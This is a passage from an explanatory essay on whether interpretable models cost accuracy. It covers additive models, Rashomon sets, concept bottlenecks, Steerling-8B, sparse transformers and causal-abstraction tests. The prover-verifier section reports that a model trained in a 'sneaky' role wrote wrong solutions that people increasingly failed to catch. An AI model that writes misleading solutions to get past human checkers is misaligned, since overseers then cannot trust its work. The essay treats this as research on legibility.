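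The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 190 in a table with 20 features to 35,245 in one with 266, so developers have to select a few. *GAMI-Net* (2020) introduced a neural network with this additive structure and a limited set of interactions. On 20 datasets with between 3 and 266 features, it predicted about as well as the other models in the comparison, including the explainable boosting machine (EBM), another additive model. GAMI-Net tends to do better when the true shapes are smooth, and the EBM when they rise and fall in steps. Even without pairs, a model with 266 graphs would be hard to understand.

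### Comparisons across many datasets

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of generalized additive models (GAMs) with black boxes. It tested seven kinds of GAM against seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. The researchers tried many settings for each model and repeatedly held back part of the data for testing, for a total of 68,500 runs, or about 245 per model per dataset. Tuning every model matters because a researcher can easily make a favourite method look good by tuning it more carefully than its rivals.

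Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. An earlier, smaller study by several of the same researchers, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, compared five kinds of GAM with six traditional models and reached the same conclusion. This conclusion is fairly modest, because it requires only that an interpretable model sometimes match the best black box. GAMs could do that and still be slightly less accurate on average.

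Sofie Goethals and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing black boxes with much simpler models, such as small trees and short sets of rules, on nearly 100 datasets. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that they preferred very small models because people can follow only about seven rules at once. For almost 70% of the datasets, a simple model could be used without losing accuracy. Simplicity reduced accuracy on the other 30% or so, which is too many for a developer to assume that a short list of rules will do. Some of those datasets might have suited a GAM, which is more flexible than seven rules.

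Percentages like these depend heavily on the choice of datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) criticises many earlier comparisons for using a few hand-picked datasets, often from the same well-known collections. It recommends treating such comparisons as exploratory and breaking the results down by the properties of the data. That seems right, because a hospital's data will differ from the average dataset, so it would learn more from knowing which kinds of data favour complex models than from knowing how often those models are more accurate.

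### Loans, arrests and manholes

Some of the clearest evidence against a large trade-off comes from credit scoring. Hoadley found that all his models with 27 to 36 features did equally well on test cases. None of the adjustments he tried for overlapping groups of customers improved on the overall scorecard. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's success was an exception.

Rudin and her collaborators later tested this in a public competition, described in INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of a talk she gave. The organisers asked participants to use credit histories from FICO (formerly Fair Isaac) to predict who would default on a loan, by building a black box and then explaining it. Rudin's team instead built interpretable models, including a scoring system that fits on a single slide, and matched the accuracy of the black boxes.

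INSEAD Knowledge mentions a simple model of loan default that was just under 1% less accurate than a comparable black box. If that means percentage points, a lender deciding on 100,000 loans would make just under 1,000 more mistakes with the simple model. A bank might well care about that difference, even if a researcher would say the two models perform similarly.

Some specialists still think lenders face a real trade-off. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) says that large collections of trees have become popular because they predict better than logistic regression, the traditional interpretable method. This is compatible with what Hoadley found, because ordinary logistic regression allows only straight lines, whereas his models combined GAMs with trees. Rudin argues that people see a trade-off partly because they compare the extremes and leave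 out the flexible but readable models in between.

Predictions of rearrest are weaker evidence that simple models can match complex ones than people often suggest. INSEAD Knowledge cites COMPAS as a complex black box that predicts no better than a simple model using age and criminal history. But COMPAS may be secret rather than complex, in which case matching it shows only that the courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy. Testing whether complexity improves accuracy requires comparing simple models with the best complex ones that researchers can train on the same records. Rudin cites several studies, including some on reoffending, in which carefully optimised scorecards did as well as black boxes.

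Her own views changed while she was trying to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included repair notes typed by dispatchers and records of cables dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped her team correct the data and define the problem better, which improved the predictions. Comparisons on fixed benchmark datasets don't measure this advantage, because researchers don't correct the data during the comparison.

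### Where researchers have found a trade-off

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, predicted the daily number of cyclists passing counters in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and temporary bike lanes. They ranked models from most to least interpretable, first by type and then by number of parameters. Among the interpretable models, the less interpretable ones tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Among the black boxes, the correlation was −0.05. Among only the models with tuned settings, the correlations were 0.38 for interpretable models and 0.2 for black boxes.

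So planners who insisted on the simplest model would probably have lost accuracy, but making a black box more complex helped less, if at all. This fits Rudin's view that the most useful models lie between a linear model and a random forest. This is only one prediction problem, though, and the ranking depends on a judgment about which types of model are easier to interpret. The test days also came from the same years as the training days, so the results don't show which models would have forecast the following year best.

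The results for text look more like DARPA's chart. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025) compared models that infer a customer's rating from the words of a review. Performance generally improved as interpretability fell, though not at every step, and in some cases an interpretable model was the better choice. A developer can turn a review into a table with a column for each word, but "not good" then looks much like "good" unless the model also accounts for how words combine.

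Newer black boxes could also widen the gap on tables. Developers train tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, on many artificial tables in advance, so they can make predictions for a new table without the usual training. If such models prove clearly more accurate than forests and similar methods, a GAM that matches a forest will no longer match the best black box. The gain would probably depend on the data, because no model can predict the part of an outcome that the features do not determine.

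### Why there are often many good models

Breiman also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same events. For example, if a statistician has 30 features and wants the best linear formula with five of them, there are about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and usually many of the resulting formulas have errors within 1% of the lowest. This worried Breiman because each formula implies a different answer about which features matter. Rudin uses the same effect to argue against him, since one of the many good models may be simple.

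Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea precise. Let L(f) be the average error of a model f on the training data, and let f* be the model with the lowest error in some class of models F. The Rashomon set contains every model in F for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where θ is the extra error that the user will tolerate. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set. If a class contains a million possible trees and 20,000 of them are nearly as good as the best, the ratio is 2%.

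A large Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model. If the set contains a good complex model and all the models that behave very much like it, one of them may be simple, because simple functions can often approximate complex ones closely. The error of that simple model is then within θ of the best.

However, the existence of many good models does not guarantee that any of them is simple. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. All of them were neural networks, so the result does not show that a scorecard would have done as well. The argument also depends on the assumption that simple models can approximate the complex ones, which Semenova and colleagues include among the conditions of their theorems.

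They also studied the effect of making models more complex on 52 datasets from a public collection. On every one, deeper trees or longer formulas reduced the error at first. After a certain point, the error hardly changed and the Rashomon ratio fell. They found that this turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity. But a turning point at a tree with 200 branches would be little help to a doctor, so where it lies also matters.

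### What noise does to the gap

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why Rashomon ratios are often large for data on crime, health, lending and education. Outcomes in these fields are noisy, meaning two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Rudin explains that noise makes a model's measured error vary more between samples, so complex models do worse on new cases than on the training data. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class are about equally good, which raises the ratio. Part of the rise therefore comes from the analysts' switch, so it is not independent evidence that the simpler class loses no accuracy.

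The two-drug rule shows how noise can shrink a gap without closing it. Suppose the four combinations of drugs are equally common and the rule is right about a share q of patients, with chance deciding the rest. A GAM without a pairwise term can follow the rule for at most three of the four combinations, for example by predicting recovery for everyone on at least one drug. Its accuracy is at most (2q + 1)/4, so it trails the rule by (2q − 1)/4:

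| Accuracy of the two-drug rule | Best accuracy without a pairwise term | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| 60% | 55% | 5 points |

In a test on 100 patients, a gap of 5 percentage points would be about as large as the typical variation due to chance, so the hospital might never notice it. The gap would still mean 500 more mistakes among 10,000 patients. We can therefore rely on Rudin's claim that the trade-off disappears when outcomes are noisy only if the class of simple models can represent the main pattern. She includes this condition in her argument, but it is easy to miss in her summaries.

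Breiman's results fit the noise explanation quite well. Nobody can tell for certain from eight measurements whether a person has diabetes, and the forest hardly improved on the single tree there. A printed letter is rarely ambiguous, and there the forest avoided almost three-quarters of the tree's mistakes. However, the letters dataset also had about 20 times as many training cases, which gives a complex model more to learn from, so noise may not be the whole explanation. A high error rate also does not prove that the data are noisy. On the glass data, the single tree was wrong about 30% of the time, yet the forest avoided over a quarter of those mistakes.

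Rudin accepts that complex neural networks perform best where the input determines the answer, as in most image recognition. Her argument is about tabular data with noisy outcomes.

### What simplifying can cost

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that simplifying always reduces both accuracy and fairness. They imagine an institution that ranks applicants and admits a fixed share of them. Each applicant's true qualification depends on their features but not on whether they belong to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. Fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that go with high qualification.

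Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a model simple if it sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the others, then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average qualification. Short decision trees and models that use only a few of the available features both work this way. They prove that for every simple model, there is a more complex one that is at least as good at every admission rate, and strictly better at some rate, both in the average qualification of those admitted and in the share of places that go to the disadvantaged group. They also prove that simplifying gives the institution a reason it did not have before to use group membership against disadvantaged applicants.

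Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. To put numbers on it, suppose 200 applicants have the same grades, 100 from each group. Those with strong essays have a true qualification of 90 and the others 50. Sixty advantaged applicants and 20 disadvantaged ones wrote strong essays. The college has 80 places and fills them at random among applicants with equal scores:

| How the college ranks applicants | Average qualification of those admitted | Places for disadvantaged applicants |
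|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays | 66 | 40 |
| Ignores essays but uses group averages | 74 | 0 |
| Reads only disadvantaged applicants' essays | 70 | About 47 |
| Reads every essay | 90 | 20 |

If the college ignores essays, it can raise the average from 66 to 74 by favouring the advantaged group, but a disadvantaged applicant with an excellent essay then has no chance. If the college reads every essay, group membership adds no information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on rules that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks rose after the rules took effect, perhaps because employers used race to guess who had a record.

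The theorem guarantees that some more complex model improves on the simple one in both respects, but the most accurate model may not. In the example, reading every essay gives the best average but halves the number of disadvantaged applicants admitted. The rule that improves both figures reads essays from only one group, so it has to use group membership, which the law may forbid. The paper's title therefore suggests more than the theorem supports, because replacing a simple model with an accurate black box might make admissions less equal.

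The theorem also doesn't cover every interpretable model. A GAM with a shape function for each feature does not put applicants into cells and average them, so it falls outside the definition. The proof also uses the true qualification of every kind of applicant, which no real college knows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that machine learning often uses a simpler model because it predicts better on new cases.

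This is why both theories can be right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem describes what an institution loses by discarding information it could have used correctly. The theorem matters most when a model drops features that are informative for some people, as the essays are, and when there are enough data to learn what those features mean. The work on Rashomon sets concerns what developers can learn from limited and noisy records, where a complex model may be unable to use the extra information. Neither theory gives the size of the loss for a particular dataset.

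### How to tell in advance

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several standard methods, such as logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, to find out whether a search for a simple model is likely to succeed. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a simple model may do as well as any of them. This check is useful because finding the best small tree or scorecard can take much more computation than running the standard methods.

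*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) suggests starting with linear models and small trees, then moving through GAMs to more complex models, and measuring the improvement at each step. On records that follow the two-drug rule, logistic regression and a GAM with no pairwise terms would both be much less accurate than a random forest. A hospital that stopped there would conclude that it needed a black box. If it added a single pairwise term for the two drugs, its model would be as accurate as the forest, and its doctors could read the model from a grid of four cells.

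## Can a large neural network be built to be understandable without losing ability?

A hospital could read its two-drug model from a grid because every column in its records already meant something to doctors, but a single pixel of an X-ray has no such meaning. A GAM fitted to X-rays would have one graph per pixel, showing how that pixel's brightness changed the odds of pneumonia. If a patient stood two centimetres to the left, every graph would apply to a different part of the body. A word means more than a pixel, but its meaning still depends on the words around it. In a medical note, "discharge" can mean that the patient went home or that a wound is leaking.

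A neural network builds its own features from the raw input, layer by layer. Ordinary training rewards features that improve prediction, whether or not they match human concepts. Researchers have tried to make networks easier to understand by having them predict through concepts people have named, removing most of their connections, and training language models to write solutions people can check.

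### Predicting through named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees. Their models work in two stages:

1. A network g turns the X-ray x into ten scores for findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.
2. A second, much smaller network f predicts the grade from those ten scores alone.

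The prediction is f(g(x)), so the X-ray can affect the grade only through the scores. Koh and colleagues also built a model that identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour, using only a weighted sum in its second stage.

They tried three ways of training the two stages and compared the results with ordinary networks:

| Model | Knees: typical error, in grades | Birds: species wrong |
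|---|---|---|
| Stages trained separately, the second on the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| First stage trained first, then the second on its scores | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Both stages trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learned to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The concept models did slightly better than the ordinary network on knees, but they had also learned from radiologists' labels for each finding. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison because it had the same labels and no bottleneck. The best concept models were about as accurate as that network on knees and made roughly 23% more mistakes on birds. Koh and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable on both tasks, which seems generous for the birds.

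The knees were probably easier because radiologists use the same ten findings to assign the grade, so the findings contain most of the information needed to predict it. The bird models also got about 3% of the attributes wrong, which is three or four per photograph.

Unlike an ordinary network, such a model lets a radiologist check and correct the scores behind its grade. If the model gives a high score for bone spurs, she can look for them on the X-ray. If she finds only a flaw in the image, she can correct the score and see how the grade changes. When Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections, accuracy rose well above the ordinary network's. But the first stage is still a black box. It might detect spurs from a marker on the film, and she could not tell this from the ten scores.

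### When a concept carries hidden information

The scores can also contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the first stage gives patients with bone spurs a score of 0.9 if their X-ray came from a specialist clinic and 0.8 if it came from a general hospital. A radiologist would read both scores as "bone spurs present", and both would count as correct in a test of the concept. But the second stage could use the difference to predict more severe arthritis for patients from the clinic. The higher grade would then appear to be based on bone spurs, even though it was partly based on where the X-ray was taken.

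Training both stages together encourages leakage because it rewards any hidden information that improves the final prediction. Training the second stage on the true concepts keeps it from learning what small differences in the scores mean. But that method misidentified the species of 24.0% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for joint training. Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the joint model being free to modify the concepts. Some of those four percentage points may therefore come from leakage, in which case the model recovered accuracy by becoming less understandable.

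Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used post-hoc methods to examine which parts of an input affected the concept scores, and found that these parts did not correspond to anything meaningful. This is concerning, though post-hoc methods can themselves mislead.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) suggests a remedy. Ordinary concept models learn to predict each concept from one part of the network's internal representation. The part that predicts bone spurs can do so accurately even if it also encodes the clinic. The paper's "minimal" models also learn to predict each part from its concept, which works well only if the part encodes little else. If the extra information was useful, removing it will presumably reduce accuracy.

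### Concepts in language models

Somebody also has to label the concepts. The knee dataset had ten labels for each of its 36,369 data points, or about 364,000 in total. Li and Huai say in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that this need for expert labour has limited the use of concept models. Language models can supply labels more cheaply, but some will be wrong, so Li and Huai propose measuring each label's uncertainty and using it in training.

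Labelling is a bigger problem for text, which can be about anything. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extends the method to classifying and generating text. It describes an earlier system that classified text using concept labels from GPT-4. The newer method does not need those labels and can handle datasets of more than 500,000 examples.

The company Guide Labs went much further with Steerling-8B, a language model released in February 2026 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe building it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They collected tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from "Mediterranean cuisine" to sarcasm. They then trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

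Just before Steerling-8B chooses a token, a concept layer rewrites the network's internal state as a sum. The sum contains the named concepts, about 100,000 others that the model learned without labels, and a remainder. Because the last step is linear, the score ℓ of each possible token y splits exactly:

ℓ(y) = Σ φ꜀(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ꜀(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the contribution of the remainder. Suppose the token "pasta" scores 6 points, of which the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" contributes 4. Removing that concept from the layer lowers the score to exactly 2. Shapley values also add up to the output, but they don't guarantee how the output will change when someone changes a feature.

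Steerling-8B also avoids a common problem with measuring the effect of each input word. Methods such as SHAP replace a word with something else, which may produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in blanks, so replacing a word with a blank gives it a normal input. The model can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output.

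According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the concept layer accounts for over 84% of the contribution to each token. This figure includes concepts the model learned without labels, so the share from concepts people defined in advance could be much smaller. The concept layer also makes up only about 4% of the parameters. The rest of the network computes how active each concept is, and that computation is as hard to follow as any other language model's. If Steerling-8B wrote that a patient had flu because the concept "respiratory infection" was active, a doctor would still not know why it was active.

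Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that inherent interpretability, as they define it, covers only certain questions about an output and does not make the whole model understandable. They also acknowledge possible leakage, where a concept labelled "sports", for example, might also encode gender. The concept's contribution would still be numerically exact, but its label would not fully describe it.

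#### What Guide Labs says about the cost

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. Steerling-8B averages 51.6, and the others range from 48.2 to 67.3. Guide Labs emphasises that the others used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, and says its model outperforms those trained with comparable amounts. This is true of LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but not of LLaDA 8B, which averages 61.8 and, by Guide Labs' estimate, also used about twice as much computation as Steerling-8B.

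These models had different training data, so the benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of the concept layer. Guide Labs has better evidence from training models with and without the layer, using the same amounts of computation. The models with it were slightly worse at predicting text, and the gap stayed about the same over a thousandfold increase in computation. If the gap is constant, the layer would hurt large models no more than small ones.

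Guide Labs fitted these trends on models much smaller than Steerling-8B, so the claim about the most capable systems is an extrapolation. Guide Labs also produced all these figures itself. Even so, a matched comparison is the right kind of test, and this one is evidence against the assumption that larger models must lose more ability when they are built to be understandable.

### Removing most of the connections

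A concept layer leaves most of the network unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the whole network easier to follow. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit connects to many others. The researchers trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights, which set the strength of these connections, to be zero.

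The researchers began with an ordinary network. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They usually reduced the number of nonzero weights gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

To measure whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it to a fixed standard with every other unit frozen at its average activity. They called that part a circuit and measured interpretability by the number of connections in it. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code about equally well.

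One circuit determines whether quoted text ends with a single or double quotation mark. One of its units responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines how many square brackets are needed to close a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would lower this average and make the model close too few brackets. When they tested the complete network, it made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error they had not yet seen is much stronger evidence that the researchers understood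 the circuit than a plausible description would be.

However, Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits this way, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. Even a small circuit may be hard to understand, and they say that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

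#### How size changes the trade-off

If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Gao and colleagues found that they could make the circuits smaller and the model more capable by enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Each unit then has fewer connections, and the model has more ways to arrange them.

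A sparse model can therefore match an ordinary one's ability, but Gao and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips multiply full grids of numbers quickly but handle scattered nonzero numbers inefficiently. Better software and training methods could reduce the extra computation, though Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never match the most advanced systems. They also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

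### Solutions that people can check

People may not need to understand a language model's internal workings if they can check what it writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. The models became more accurate, but their solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

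In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They report that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the heavily trained model as on those from a less trained one.

The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, to satisfy a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two phases:

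1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In its "sneaky" role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

The next verifier also learned from these solutions, so the same tricks were less likely to work again. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and people judged them more reliably. By the end, they were as easy to check as the model's solutions before this training. But accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

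As a side effect of the method, people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on. The researchers say the pilot study that found this may have been flawed, but the result is what one would expect from training a model to mislead a careful reader.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the loss, because their model had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tested this on similar problems with much smaller models. Their solver was right 57.0% of the time, and 56.9% of the answers were right after a second model rewrote its solutions. A single model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had trained theirs was right only 22.3%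 of the time, though Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.

So the accuracy loss nearly disappeared, but the rewritten solution is a post-hoc explanation. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the solver's answer, even if it reaches that answer in a completely different way. This doesn't matter if readers can check every step, because a valid solution is good evidence for its answer regardless of how it was produced. But the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator almost always kept the solver's answer. The method is useful only if readers can find the errors in the rewritten versions of those wrong solutions, and Kim and Lee did not test it on people. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured.

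Both experiments used school problems with known answers. They don't show how much accuracy a model would lose by making research mathematics easy to check, or whether the training would work for questions whose answers nobody can grade.

### Where the cost falls

Developers can often trade one drawback of interpretability for another. A sparse transformer can keep its accuracy if developers use more computation. A separate translator can keep the solver's accuracy, but its text may not describe how the solver reached the answer. A concept model needs little extra computation to run, but it works only for subjects in which people have defined and labelled useful concepts. A claim that interpretability has no drawbacks may therefore be true only of accuracy.

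The loss of generality matters least for narrow tasks. Grading knee X-rays, for example, requires only ten concepts, which radiologists already record. A general-purpose model needs concepts for everything its users might ask about. Guide Labs attempted this with a list of 33,000, but its model also relies on about three times as many concepts that nobody defined in advance.

All these models are small by 2026 standards. Companies mostly keep the sizes of their leading systems secret, but Kimi K2, an openly available model from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 125 times as many as Steerling-8B, and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Even those 32 billion are roughly a thousand times the number of nonzero weights at which Gao and colleagues began to have trouble.

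Steerling-8B also used relatively little computation in training, about 6.5 × 10²² operations by the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The same estimate gives about five times as many for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Even the sparse models that Gao and colleagues hope to build would only match GPT-3's capability.

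## Can a simple and accurate account be drawn from a network that was not built for it?

Developers still build the most capable models without concept layers or sparse connections, so understanding how these models work requires studying the finished networks. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for understandable algorithms inside trained networks. LIME and other surrogates only have to match a model's outputs, but an algorithm that researchers claim a network follows must also match the network's intermediate steps.

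### Swapping one value for another

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, warn against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. Under their stricter standard, a simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each step matches some part of the network, so that changing the step has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part. Researchers can test this because they can read and change every value inside a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain.

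Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* works through the example of a network that correctly adds three numbers. Suppose researchers think that it adds the first two, stores the result in a particular hidden unit, and then adds the third. They can test this as follows:

1. Work through the algorithm for 1, 3 and 5. The stored sum is 4 and the answer is 9.
2. Work through it for 4, 5 and 6. The stored sum is 9 and the answer is 15.
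3. Go back to 1, 3 and 5, but replace the stored 4 with the 9 from the second calculation. The answer becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Do the same to the network. Run it on 1, 3 and 5, but give the hidden unit the value it had for 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 14.

This swap is called an interchange intervention. If the unit holds something else, the output will usually be different:

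| What the unit holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |
| The first number | 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 12 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 14 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |

One swap can't distinguish all the possibilities, because two rows give 12. Taking the value from 4, 5 and 7 instead would separate those two, giving 12 for one row and 13 for the other. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and measure fidelity as the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

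All five networks in the table add correctly, so without swaps the researchers could not tell which one they have, no matter how many ordinary sums they tried. The Stanford researchers report that a network can be perfectly accurate on a task and still fail the swap test.

The swap test is also stricter than finding the right information inside a network. Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to read a quantity from a network's internal values. A probe might read the sum of the first two numbers from a unit that no later part of the network uses. Swapping that unit's value would leave the output at 9. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, proposed the swap test to verify experimentally what a part of the network does.

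### How GPT-2 adds three numbers

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied the test to a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes, then tested several hypotheses at each of its 12 layers.

The network held the three numbers separately up to the fourth layer and held only their total by the eleventh. In the layers between, the hypothesis that it had added the first two numbers fitted better than the hypothesis that it had added either other pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot use the third number while processing the second. But the fit was only partial, and the network seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

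One account, that the network somehow gets from the three numbers to their total, passed every swap in every layer. It is true, but it doesn't explain how the network adds. An account with no content can therefore easily achieve perfect fidelity, so researchers also have to ask how much an account commits them to.

Partial fidelity is also hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues point out that if 70% of swaps work, the account could be mostly right or completely misleading. They suggest using different accounts for different inputs and admitting that some inputs have no explanation yet. They tried this on a second task, in which GPT-2 evaluated short logical expressions. In one comparison, no single account covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs with perfect fidelity, but a combination covered 75%. In another, a combination covered 88%.

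This seems better than reporting an average, because the user learns where the account applies. However, Pîslar and colleagues drew up their lists by testing every pair of inputs. That is practical for 64 expressions or 1,000 sums, but not for everything someone might type into a chatbot.

### When the matching does all the work

Networks usually spread information across many units, so researchers rarely match a step of an algorithm with a single unit. They use a function called an alignment map to convert the network's internal values into new ones, and then match the step with some of those. Most researchers use a linear map, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if there is no limit on the map's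 complexity.

They proved that almost any algorithm for a task then passes the test perfectly on almost any network that does the task. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to recover the input, and that some state of each layer would produce each possible output. Both are roughly true of many networks. A complicated enough map can then recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and put the network into whatever state gives the answer the algorithm predicts, so the researchers have found the algorithm in their own map.

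The experiments tested language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the person who isn't giving. With a complicated map, this algorithm matched even untrained models with random weights on every swap.

Much of the reply comes from the same paper. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names they had not used to fit it, the match broke down. An algorithm for working out who received the mango should not depend on the names, so this was good evidence that the map had memorised its examples. Linear maps also gave more sensible results, coming close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task.

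Preferring simple maps therefore seems reasonable, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the preference formally. Other researchers have found evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss that information. Counting the map as part of the explanation would help. If researchers need a large neural network to connect a two-line algorithm with a model, their explanation of the model includes that network as well as the two lines.

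### When incompatible accounts pass the same test

Swaps seem the obvious way to tell whether a network that follows the two-drug rule counts the drugs or checks separately for each drug without the other.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that compute this rule, known as XOR. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 parts of the network that reproduced the rule on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also searched the network for places where each of two different algorithms for the rule would pass the swap test. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them with the network.

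So there were more than 45,000 accounts of a network with six hidden units. Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different units, so the total makes the problem look worse than it is. That difference might not matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm, but the swap test could not determine which of the two algorithms was right either.

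XOR has only four inputs, so there are few tests that a wrong account could fail. A harder task might rule out more accounts, and Méloux and colleagues did find fewer when they trained networks on several rules at once. But the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two units each to five. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but think that someone has to show why.

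They also consider whether a unique account is necessary. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour may be happy with any account that lets her do so.

This is a good reply for the engineer, but it is less helpful to a doctor who wants to know what the system really did, since two accounts that both pass can differ on that. A cautious doctor could believe only what all the passing accounts have in common. For the two-drug network, they would all include its use of both drugs, which may be enough for many purposes.

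### New kinds of input

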